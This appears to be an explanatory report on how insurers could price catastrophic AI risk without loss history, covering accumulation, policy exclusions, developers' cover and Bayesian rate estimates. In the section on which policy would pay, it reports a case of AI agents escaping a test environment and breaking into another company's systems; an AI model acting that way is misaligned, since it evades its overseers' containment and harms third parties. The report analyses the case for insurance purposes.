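# Pricing insurance for catastrophic AI risk without a loss history

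## What does an insurer need to know to set a price?

An insurer charges a customer a fixed sum, the premium, and promises to pay for a specified loss if it happens. It has to set the premium before anyone knows whether the loss will happen. For most kinds of insurance, it uses records of many thousands of past losses, such as house fires or car crashes, to estimate how many to expect next year and what they will cost. Insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes. Businesses have lost money through AI systems, and some have ended up in court, but no insurer has yet paid a claim for a catastrophe caused by an AI system.

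Businesses that use AI still want cover, and some scholars hope that insurers could push frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to take more care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes that case. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

### The parts of a premium

In an invented example, an insurer covers 10,000 similar warehouses against fire. About 50 catch fire each year, so the frequency is 0.5% per warehouse. Severity is the cost of each fire. Of the 50 fires, 40 cost $50,000 each, eight cost $500,000 each, and two destroy a whole building at $2 million each. Together they cost $10 million a year, an average of $200,000 per fire. Multiplying frequency by average severity gives the pure premium, which is the expected yearly loss on a policy: 0.005 × $200,000 = $1,000 per warehouse.

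The premium is the estimated average loss plus the insurer's expenses, its profit and a risk load, which is a charge for volatility, for the capital the insurer must hold and for uncertainty in the estimate. Insurers have decades of fire claims, so that uncertainty is small for fire, but without any claims the charge for it can become the largest part of the premium.

Few policies cover a loss from the first dollar to the last. The warehouse owner might pay the first $50,000 of any fire loss, which is called the retention. The policy then pays up to its limit of $950,000. A separate policy, often from another insurer, can cover the next band of loss, above $1 million. Insurers call each band a layer.

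| Layer of loss from one fire | Who pays | Fires a year that go into it | Yearly cost, all warehouses | Expected cost per warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $50,000 | Owner | 50 | $2.5 million | $250 |
| $50,000 to $1 million | First insurer | 10 | $5.5 million | $550 |
| $1 million to $2 million | Second insurer | 2 | $2 million | $200 |

The top layer is the cheapest and has the least data to support its price. Ten years of records contain 500 fires, of which only 20 caused losses above $1 million. If there had by chance been 25 of these large fires, the estimated price would be a quarter higher for the top layer but less than a tenth higher for the layer below. Catastrophe cover is in the highest layers, so insurers have few claims to base a price on, even in long-established lines of business.

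The first insurer could also sell all the cover itself and pass the top layer to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Each insurer and reinsurer decides how much it is prepared to lose on one risk, and those amounts together make up the market's capacity. For frontier developers capacity is small. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, puts the visible ceiling in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, where a large company can buy billions in property cover. (Fathom, which promotes private bodies to verify AI systems, sponsored the paper.)

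### Why pooling works for fires and fails under accumulation

If the warehouses burn independently of one another, the insurer can expect between about 36 and 64 fires in nineteen years out of twenty. An insurer with only 100 warehouses can't predict its losses as reliably. It collects $100,000 a year in pure premium, and one total loss would use up twenty years of that income. The textbook chapter *The Insurance Solution and Institutions* gives the general rule, called the law of large numbers, that the more exposures an insurer holds, the smaller its risk of missing the forecast. The error in the average cost per policy shrinks with the square root of the number of policies, so having a hundred times as many policies cuts the error to a tenth.

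Now suppose that one supplier put the same faulty battery charger into all 10,000 warehouses, and that in one year out of 200 the fault sets them all on fire. Each owner still has a 0.5% chance of a fire at the same average cost, so the pure premium is still $1,000. But the insurer now pays nothing in 199 years out of 200 and $2 billion in the other, while collecting $10 million a year in pure premiums. When one cause produces losses on many policies at the same time, it is called accumulation.

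Correlation does not have to be anywhere near total to spoil the pool. Let σ be the standard deviation of one policy's yearly loss and ρ the correlation between any two policies. The standard deviation of the average loss over n policies is then

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).

The standard deviation of the average loss per policy falls towards zero as the insurer sells more policies if their losses are uncorrelated, but if the losses have a positive correlation ρ, it never drops below σ√ρ, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss on one policy. In the warehouse example, σ is about $32,000 and the pure premium is $1,000. With 10,000 policies, the standard deviation of the average loss is about $320 if fires are independent, and a correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about $3,200.

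Thousands of unrelated companies run their products on the same few AI models, so AI risk is more like the faulty charger than ordinary fire. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, said that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". The comparison has limits because companies use the same model for different tasks and check its output with different degrees of care. A large part of an insurer's task would be to find out how correlated losses remain despite those differences.

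### What counts as a catastrophic AI loss, and who would owe it

A catastrophic AI loss is large harm to third parties that arises in one of three ways. Someone may misuse a model, for instance to write malicious code that shuts down services across an economy. To price this risk, an insurer needs evidence about the people who want to do harm and what the model adds to their abilities. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human direction, may also do harm through its own actions, so the insurer needs evidence of how the agent behaves when it is not monitored. Finally, one model may fail in many firms at once, as when the same error enters medical advice at hundreds of hospitals, so the insurer needs to know how many policyholders share a model.

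The definition excludes most of today's AI lawsuits. For example, Anthropic, a frontier developer, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, but an insurer can learn little from that sum about what a runaway agent might cost.

Liability insurance pays only if somebody legally owes damages. For AI, that would most likely be either the frontier developer or the deployer, a business that uses someone else's model in its own products or work. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) lists what a claimant against a provider of generative AI typically has to prove: actual harm to a third party, a breach of a duty of care or of a contract, and a direct causal link between the breach and the harm. Each of these is uncertain for AI, and courts are still working out how far software counts as a product under product liability law. Agents add to the uncertainty. In the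 same work, Christoph Krieg of Peak3, a company in the ZhongAn insurance group, warns that their autonomous actions can make it difficult to trace the cause of a loss and to say whether the developer, deployer or user is responsible.

Contracts shift some of the liability between developers and deployers. OpenAI's standard business terms, as CSIS reports them, cap its total liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months. Such a cap limits what a deployer can recover from the developer. But a catastrophe would bring lawsuits from bystanders, and because they did not sign the contract, the cap does not by itself protect the developer from them.

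Insurers need to price deployers' liability separately from frontier developers' liability. Deployers are numerous and most of their losses would be modest, so insurers could pool these risks if deployers didn't share models, which could cause many losses at once. Frontier developers are a handful of companies, each with a small chance of an enormous loss. There will never be enough of them for pooling to make losses much more predictable.

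### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for telling insurable risks from uninsurable ones. In an October 2025 report, Jia and colleagues applied these criteria to generative AI and found that it fails to meet three of them under traditional insurance models. They wrote the report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers.

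| Criterion | What an insurable risk requires | Finding for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses come by chance, in a pattern insurers can estimate | Hard to judge without systematic validation of outputs |
| Maximum possible loss | Insurers can bear the worst case | **Violated**: faulty or malicious code could cause massive disruption |
| Average loss amount | A typical loss is moderate | **Violated**: single incidents can bring heavy damage and fines |
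| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate, over many similar risks | Little data now, but enough losses likely in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The customer does not know far more than the insurer | **Violated**: insurers struggle to verify the risk or its management |
| Adequate premiums | Premiums cover costs and stay affordable | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts smaller firms |
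| Acceptable coverage limits | Customers find the limits high enough | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Consistency with public policy | Cover fits social values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | Cover complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still moving |

All three violations are actuarial, meaning they concern the loss itself and not the market or the law. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the grading is a matter of judgment and offer it as a basis for discussion. CSIS names the same three failures in its discussion of the framework, but its opening summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss amount.

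Frequency is among the requirements that catastrophic AI risk fails to meet. Insurers can reasonably expect claims for chatbot errors and leaked data to become common enough to study, but the same would be true of catastrophes only if a great many occurred. Average loss is also hard to estimate. CSIS cites losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright dispute, and treats the cases as one kind of failure, in which a system confidently produces false content. The copyright dispute doesn't fit that description, and neither does a deepfake fraud on the same list. The range is better evidence that "AI risk" is several risks, each of which needs its own severity estimate.

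Information asymmetry causes two problems, moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard means that customers take less care because someone else will pay. Trout argues that it grows mainly with the policy limit, and lists retentions and monitoring among the remedies. Adverse selection means that the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. CSIS calls information asymmetry the most fundamental failure. That ranking suits a sponsor that promotes verification, but it looks doubtful for catastrophic loss, because an insurer that could see a developer's safeguards perfectly would still face the same maximum loss.

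In February 2025, the Geneva Association also surveyed 600 people with a say in corporate insurance decisions, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% saw a need for cover against generative AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. According to the trade publication Carrier Management (2025), the survey's charts show that about half would pay 10 to 20% more and over 15% would pay more than that.

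These figures overstate demand. Every respondent already used generative AI at work and had bought or renewed insurance within three years, and Jia and colleagues advise caution about the surprisingly high willingness to pay. Interest was also strongest among heavy users and firms that had suffered severe failures, as adverse selection would predict. Willingness to pay limits the premium an insurer can charge but doesn't help it estimate the expected loss.

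### No claims, a changing hazard and correlated losses

Cyber insurance had similar problems. *Ten Key Questions on Cyber Risk*, an earlier Geneva Association study, listed the main ones as lack of data, risk of change, accumulation and moral hazard. But *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) could test Berliner's criteria against 994 recorded losses. There are no recorded losses from catastrophic AI risk, and a few years without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. A disaster with a 20% chance of happening each year would still have about a 41% chance of not happening in four years. Jia and colleagues recommend using simulation in place of the missing history, but the difficulty is then in choosing the simulation's assumptions.

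Even if insurers had claims data, it would not be enough to set a price, because the hazard changes with each model. Ten years of fire records are useful because most of the warehouses they describe are still standing, but a claim from last year's model describes a system that the developer may already have replaced, perhaps with one that makes fewer mistakes and can do more damage when it makes them. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, in a contribution to the Geneva Association's report, adds that it is hard even to choose when to assess a model that keeps changing, and that a general-purpose model can receive so many kinds of request that nobody can anticipate every incident.

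Correlation would still be a problem if both of those difficulties disappeared. The insurer of the 10,000 faulty chargers knows the probability and the cost exactly, but it still has to find $2 billion in the bad year. To prepare for that year, it can sell lower limits, hold far more capital and charge for it, or find someone else to take the top layer of losses.

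## What AI losses will insurers cover today, and what do they exclude?

Insurers already cover a good deal of AI risk, mostly without having decided to. An ordinary liability policy covers certain kinds of harm whatever tool caused them, so when a company starts using AI, its insurer takes on the new risk for the same premium. Insurers call this silent AI cover, because the policy neither mentions AI losses nor excludes them. Some insurers are now preparing to withdraw this cover. Frontier AI developers, meanwhile, want far more cover than anyone will sell them.

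### How a policy covers AI without mentioning it

Most businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays the damages they owe to others for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation. If a factory robot crushes a visitor's foot, the insurer owes the same amount whether a worn cable or a faulty AI model moved the arm. Companies often also buy errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which pays for professional mistakes; directors and officers (D&O) insurance, which protects executives sued over how they ran the company; and cyber insurance, which pays for the costs of hacking and lost data. Any of these policies can contain silent AI cover.

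The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. The estimate does not measure how much AI risk is uninsured.

Silent cover is awkward for insurers because they have not charged for it. Suppose a landscaping firm pays $5,000 a year for general liability cover, a price its insurer based on the firm's payroll. The firm then lets an AI agent handle its scheduling and weedkiller orders. The premium stays at $5,000 until the policy renews, and may stay there afterwards if the renewal form has no question about AI. The insurer also doesn't know which model the agent runs on, so it cannot judge its accumulation, meaning how much it could owe across all its policies if that model failed.

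Customers can't fully rely on silent cover either. Hindustan Times reports that the think tank RAND found AI losses don't fit neatly into existing categories of insurance, which leaves room for disputes about who pays. Exclusions written long before generative AI can also remove cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, which advises policyholders, lists professional services, data and intellectual property among the exclusions insurers could invoke. For example, a general liability policy with a professional services exclusion might cover an injury to a visitor caused by an engineering firm's robot, but not a loss caused by the firm's AI miscalculating the load on a beam.

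### What the new exclusions remove

An insurer can remove silent cover by attaching an endorsement, a clause that changes the standard policy. Many US insurers take their standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional endorsements on generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes what each one excludes.

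| Exclusion | Policy it changes | Losses it removes | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI | Losses from other kinds of AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI | Bodily injury and property damage, even from generative AI |
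| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI | Losses from other kinds of AI |
| "Absolute" exclusion | Some D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies | Liability arising from the use or development of AI | Very little that involves AI |

The choice between CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 matters a great deal for catastrophic loss. If a hospital group's insurer attaches CG 40 48, the group loses cover for defamation of a surgeon by its chatbot but keeps cover for injuries to patients caused by the chatbot's advice, unless another exclusion applies. CG 40 47 removes both kinds of cover. CG 35 08 affects companies that face claims over products or finished work after handing them over. It could become important for AI developers if courts decide that a model is a product.

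The absolute exclusion goes much further. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted the best-known version, and according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, such exclusions first appeared in D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies in 2025. (Fiduciary policies protect people who manage pension and benefit plans.) According to *The AI Exclusion Wave*, this kind of wording targets the use and development of AI, content that AI generates, failure to identify AI content that came from someone else, and breaches of a company's own rules on AI. A company that has never used AI could therefore lose cover, for instance if its staff accepted a supplier's forged safety certificate without noticing that AI had produced it.

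Small differences in wording can decide a claim. Bloomberg Law contrasts exclusions of claims "for" a particular loss with exclusions of claims "arising out of" AI output. For example, a hotel's chatbot might draft a pool maintenance schedule that lists the same chlorine treatment twice. An employee follows it, and several guests are burned and sue for careless maintenance. An exclusion of claims for AI-generated content probably wouldn't apply, because the guests are suing over the maintenance. But if the policy excludes any claim arising out of AI-generated content, the insurer can trace the burns back to the schedule and refuse to pay. National Law Review summarises all three ISO forms with the words "arising from", which is closer to the broader wording.

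An exclusion's scope also depends on how it defines AI. Some exclusions extend to "similar automated decision-making systems", a phrase that, according to Bloomberg Law, could reach losses with only an incidental connection to AI. The ISO forms are narrower because they concern generative AI, which does not include, for example, a vision system that sorts parcels.

It is less clear whether the current exclusions apply to losses caused by AI agents. Most agents run on generative models, and an agent that deletes a database does so by generating a command, so an insurer could argue that the current forms already exclude the loss. The customer could answer that the forms concern content, while the damage came from an action. Verisk's spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company is considering more optional exclusions, including one for agentic AI. A separate exclusion would settle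 the question for policies that include it, but it might also help customers whose policies don't, because they could argue that the older wording must have left agents covered.

### Filing an exclusion and using it

American insurers generally have to file their policy forms with state regulators before or soon after they start using them. By the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review cited by Bloomberg Law. About 48 insurers could account for that total if each filed one exclusion in every one of those states. The count also doesn't measure how many customers have the exclusion in their policies.

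American International Group (AIG) and Chubb are among the insurers that can now use ISO's exclusions if they wish. AIG's spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, which he described as common practice. AIG's filing is therefore weak evidence of what its underwriters think of AI.

Reports differ on how widely insurers use AI exclusions. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that thousands of policies carried the ISO exclusion by September 2026, and warns that brokers may not have noticed the gaps. Bloomberg Law, writing after Anthropic filed to go public in October, calls the rollout of AI exclusions limited to date. Both can be right, because the United States has millions of businesses, so a few thousand policies would be a small fraction of the market. In cyber insurance,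 *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, reported in December that insurers had not yet widely adopted exclusions that would leave the victim of a rogue agent without cover.

Brokers are trying to keep insurers from excluding AI. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers in late 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer did it. John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, said that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh represents buyers, so it has an obvious interest in broader coverage. But it is also the world's largest insurance broker, so an insurer that ignores the threat could lose business. Studer's letter conceded that AI agents and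 autonomous decisions bring "genuinely novel exposures" that brokers, insurers and clients will have to manage together.

The filings still matter because cover could change quickly. Liability policies usually last a year, so an insurer that has a form ready can attach it to each policy at renewal and could have the exclusion across its whole portfolio within twelve months. Customers might therefore have silent cover for the first big AI loss but lose it before the second. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers in July as preparing to exclude AI.

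### Which policy would pay if an agent attacked a company?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stewarts use the case to examine which insurance policies would pay, and the answer is quite different for the victim and the company that ran the agents.

The victim is in a better position to claim, because cyber policies typically cover unauthorised access, malicious code and attacks that overload a service, whoever or whatever is behind them. The victim could claim for its emergency response, restoring data, income lost while its systems were down and possibly claims by its own customers. It does not have to prove that anyone intended the attack or was careless.

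Coverage is less straightforward for the agent's operator. Its cyber policy may pay for an attack on someone else if the policy covers "system failure" and the facts fit the policy's definition, but that is hard to establish when the agent was acting outside the operator's systems. E&O insurance generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the operator, so the victim would have to identify something the operator did or failed to do, such as leaving a test environment connected to the internet. If the agent found a way out that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, the operator might owe nothing, and then its liability insurer would owe nothing either.

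| Loss | Policy that might pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a company | The victim's cyber policy | The policy limit |
| The victim sues the agent's operator | The operator's E&O policy | The victim has to show a wrongful act |
| A foreign state uses a model to attack many companies | The victims' cyber policies | Insurers widely exclude state-sponsored attacks |
| AI advice or an AI-controlled machine injures people | The deployer's general liability or E&O policy | CG 40 47, where attached, and older exclusions |
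| Shareholders sue executives after an AI disaster | The developer's or deployer's D&O policy | An absolute AI exclusion, where attached |

The exclusion for state-sponsored attacks leaves a serious gap in cover for catastrophic misuse, because governments are among the attackers most able to use a model to attack a whole economy. A victim's cover could depend on whether investigators can establish who instructed the model. Stewarts trace the exclusion to bulletins from the insurance market Lloyd's of London in 2022 and 2024.

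An insurer that pays a victim's claim can usually take over the victim's right to sue whoever caused the loss. A single attack on a thousand companies could therefore produce a thousand insured claims, and the insurers could then try to recover the money from one AI developer. How much they recovered would depend on the developer's own insurance and assets.

### How much cover frontier developers have

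OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is consistent with the ceiling in the low hundreds of millions that CSIS found for frontier developers, though neither figure is a published policy limit. Developers also hold ordinary general liability and cyber policies. Policies written for AI losses add little to these amounts. Munich Re, a reinsurer that covers errors by AI models, offers limits of up to $50 million.

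Developers would buy more cover if they could. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies are willing to pay for billions of dollars of liability cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers that specialise in AI also put the companies' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers profit from alarm about uninsured losses, and a potential liability is much larger than an expected one. Their claim that cover is scarce is more reliable than their estimate of the liabilities, because Marsh's Studer, who has to find cover for clients, also says there is too little capacity, although he adds that this is changing.

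Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to sell shares to the public. It warned that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity or expertise to underwrite cover on the scale of the harm (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also warned that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on commercially reasonable terms, or at all (quoted in an analysis in National Law Review).

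More capital would let insurers offer more coverage, but it wouldn't give them the expertise to estimate how likely a loss is. Without that estimate, an insurer might refuse to quote, or add a risk load so high that the developer prefers to keep the risk.

A risk factor in a prospectus is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. Companies include them partly so that shareholders can't later complain they weren't warned. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. The insurance passage is more informative about who pays. Anthropic's shareholders bear losses above whatever cover the company can buy until its money runs out, and victims bear any losses beyond that.

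### Contracts and settlements

A developer can also limit its losses by contract, as OpenAI does by capping its liability at twelve months' fees. Suppose a payroll company pays $200,000 a year to a developer with the same cap, and the model sends thousands of salaries to the wrong accounts, at a cost of $30 million. If the cap holds, the payroll company can recover at most $200,000 from the developer. The payroll company and its insurers bear the other $29.8 million, and the company may have to pay all of it if its E&O policy has an absolute AI exclusion.

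An indemnity is a promise to pay for losses that someone else suffers, and AI vendors commonly give one to customers who face copyright claims over a model's output. Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities and rising D&O costs, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. An uncapped indemnity is especially hard to insure because the developer's liability has no upper limit, while its insurer will only promise to pay up to a fixed one. If many customers relied on the indemnity over the same flaw in one model, the developer would face all the claims together. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of risks that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient" (quoted in International Business Times, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*).

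According to Sellers, Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement, the largest known in AI, compensates authors whose books Anthropic allegedly used for training without permission. A court approved it in July 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*, citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic paid $300 million during 2025 and still recorded $1.2 billion as a liability at the end of June 2026.

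| Amount | US dollars | Multiple of OpenAI's reported cover |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's highest limit for AI model errors | $50 million | 0.17 |
| OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks | $300 million | 1 |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors | $1.5 billion | 5 |
| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | $131.7 billion | 439 |

The last figure is from the prospectus, as reported by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic could have paid the settlement almost ninety times over, so its thin insurance did not leave the authors without compensation. More claims are pending, including suits by music publishers, Canadian news publishers and authors who opted out of the settlement. OpenAI also faces copyright claims, and a wrongful death suit from the parents of a teenager who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. Social media companies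 could often rely on Section 230, a 1996 American law that largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics doubts that it will protect AI companies, because their models help to create the content.

Even a large cash reserve may not be an adequate substitute for insurance against a catastrophe. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. Anthropic expects to pay from revenue and new investment. A disaster caused by its own model could cut off both just as the damages came due, and the cloud providers would then compete with the victims for its remaining cash.

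### Paying from investors' money or a captive

OpenAI has considered insuring itself by setting aside some of its investors' money for future claims. It has also discussed forming a captive, an insurance company that it would own. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek summary of the Financial Times report, adds that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for internet-era liabilities.

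Funding a captive insurer mostly moves money within the same corporate group. If OpenAI put $1 billion into a captive and then lost a $3 billion lawsuit, the captive could pay the first $1 billion and OpenAI would owe the rest. Because OpenAI would be its only customer, the captive would have no premiums from other companies to help pay the loss.

Money in a captive is still harder to spend on computing, because it belongs to a regulated insurer, so more of it should be there when a claim arrives. A captive can also buy reinsurance, which reinsurers normally sell only to insurance companies. OpenAI could keep the first $1 billion of any loss in its captive and seek a reinsurer for the layer above. That would help if insurers objected mainly to paying for frequent, moderate lawsuits, but a reinsurer worried about one enormous loss would still be asked to cover the part of that loss above $1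 billion.

A captive also has to charge its owner a premium, partly for tax and regulatory reasons, and it has no more claims history than an outside insurer. The owner may know much more about its models, but it has reasons to choose a low premium.

### Is the alarm exaggerated?

For ordinary losses, much of the alarm about AI exclusions looks exaggerated. Few policies seem to carry the new exclusions so far, and the largest broker is working against them. Where no exclusion applies, older policies' broad wording can protect a customer better than new AI cover. Bloomberg Law notes that some AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain. On that view, a business should worry less about AI exclusions than about older exclusions it has never read closely. Insurers are also starting to fill gaps.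 Cowbell, for example, has announced a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents, available from January 2027.

This reassurance depends on courts reading old policies generously, and few have had the chance. It also does not extend to catastrophes, which Bloomberg Law partly accepts. Its advice concerns events that are severe but not catastrophic, and it says insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes harm on a civilisational scale.

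Silent cover can work for scattered AI losses but fail when many customers have losses at once. Suppose an insurer sells general liability policies that don't mention AI to 10,000 businesses. Each pays $5,000 a year for a limit of $1 million, so the insurer collects $50 million a year. In an ordinary year, ten customers have AI-related claims averaging $50,000. The insurer pays $500,000, or 1% of premiums, and may never notice that AI was involved. Now suppose 3,000 of the customers use the same AI model, and a fault in it causes one in ten of them a loss of at least $1 million. The insurer owes $300 million, or six years of premiums, which could make it insolvent. Even if it pays in full, a customer with $5 million in damages receives only $1 million.

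Many catastrophic losses would also fall outside the kinds of harm these policies cover. If malicious code written by an AI shut down thousands of businesses, most of the harm would be lost income and corrupted data. Under ISO's standard general liability form, electronic data is not tangible property, so a claim for lost data would generally fail even without an AI exclusion. The businesses would turn to their own cyber policies, which have lower limits and exclude state-sponsored attacks.

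Insurers therefore have a reasonable case for acting before the bad year comes. An exclusion is a crude way to do it, because it removes cover for the $500,000 of ordinary claims along with the $300 million. An insurer could instead keep the ordinary cover and cap its total annual payout for failures of any one model. To set that cap and price the risk below it, the insurer would have to estimate how likely a shared failure is and how many customers it would hit, which an exclusion doesn't require.

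## How can a premium be calculated when no claim has been paid?

An insurer with no claims to study can use the same formula as one with thousands:

premium = expected loss to the layer + risk load + expenses,

where expenses include the insurer's profit. The expected loss depends on which layer the insurer sells. Let X be the loss, a the attachment point (the amount of loss at which the policy starts to pay) and l the width of the layer. The policy pays

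min(max(X − a, 0), l).

Suppose a frontier developer buys a $300 million layer of insurance above a $100 million retention. The policy pays nothing on a $60 million loss, $150 million on a $250 million loss and $300 million on a $5 billion loss. If the insurer estimates the annual chance of the $250 million loss at 2% and of the $5 billion loss at 1%, the pure premium is 0.02 × $150 million + 0.01 × $300 million = $6 million. If the risk load and expenses bring the premium to $12 million, the rate on line (the premium divided by the limit) is 4%.

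The limit makes the insurer's task easier because the insurer pays $300 million whether the worst disaster costs $5 billion or $500 billion. It still has to know how often losses will reach the layer. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard paper on estimating AI catastrophes, starts from a standard insurance model called the compound Poisson process. In this model, events happen at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a loss drawn from the same distribution. The pure premium is then λ times the average payment per event.

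### What five years without an event can prove

If events happen at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). At a rate of 0.6 a year, the chance of five years without an event is about 5%. Five event-free years are therefore reasonable evidence against any rate above 0.6, or one catastrophe every 20 months, but only weak evidence against a rate of one every five years.

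To set a price, the insurer needs a single rate, not just an upper bound. Bayesian statistics can provide one by combining the observations with a prior, which describes how plausible each rate seemed beforehand. A flat prior treats all rates as equally plausible. *Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes* (2020) shows that, after T years with no events, this prior gives an average rate of 1/T, or 0.2 a year after five years. *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011) instead recommends the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the rate. This prior has the advantage of giving an astronomer compatible answers whether she estimates the rate of meteors or the average time between them. After five years with no events, it gives an average rate of 0.1 a year.

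Neither prior contains information about AI, but choosing one over the other changes the pure premium on a $500 million limit by $50 million if every event exhausts the limit.

| Prior | Average rate after five event-free years | 95% upper bound | Pure premium on $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.20 a year | 0.60 | $100 million |
| Jeffreys | 0.10 a year | 0.38 | $50 million |
| Expert's guess averaging 1% a year | 0.0095 a year | 0.03 | $4.8 million |

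The first two premiums fall to about $83 million and $44 million if the policy pays its limit only once a year, because the insurer then pays nothing for a second event that year. *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) considers another candidate prior, proportional to 1/λ, but this prior gives no usable answer with zero events because it concentrates all the probability at a rate of zero.

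Physicists face the same problem when a detector records nothing. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* reports that the upper bound hardly changes with the prior, provided the prior fits what the detector could have observed. That condition is reasonable for an experiment, because researchers rarely build a detector that has no chance of detecting anything. An insurer cannot make the same assumption, because a catastrophe that happens once in 200 years is well worth insuring against, yet five years of observation would rarely reveal it.

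The last row of the table is closer to an insurer's real position. It assumes that an expert's prior averages 1% a year, with lower rates more plausible than higher ones. Five event-free years reduce that average only to 0.95%. The price therefore depends almost entirely on the expert's judgment, so the method used to elicit it matters a great deal. With a flat prior instead, the insurer would need about 300 event-free years to bring the upper bound down to 1%.

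An insurer could try to gather evidence faster by counting each developer separately. Five developers observed for five years without a claim give 25 developer-years and an upper bound of 0.12 claims per developer per year. But the developers use similar methods and face the same attackers, so the insurer learns less than it would from 25 independent developer-years.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant. If the hazard has instead doubled every year, the earliest of the five years counts only a sixteenth as much as the latest, and all five together equal 1.94 years at today's rate. The average estimates rise to 0.52 a year with a flat prior and 0.26 with a Jeffreys prior, and the pure premium on $500 million rises to between $129 million and $258 million. Nobody has measured whether the hazard is doubling. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues,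 2026) points out that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, but longer tasks don't translate directly into more disasters. The paper concludes that insurers can't use their usual plan for a new market of selling low limits, waiting for claims and then expanding, because the claims would soon be out of date. Trout's co-authors include staff of insurers, brokers and AI developers.

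### How a catastrophe model works

Instead of counting disasters, an insurer can simulate them. A catastrophe model for hurricanes has four steps:

1. **Hazard.** The modeller generates many thousands of artificial years of storms, each storm with its own track and wind speeds, in line with weather records and physics.
2. **Exposure.** The insurer supplies the location, construction and value of every building it covers.
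3. **Vulnerability.** Engineers estimate how much damage each type of building suffers at each wind speed.
4. **Financial terms.** The model applies the retention and limit of each policy to the damage.

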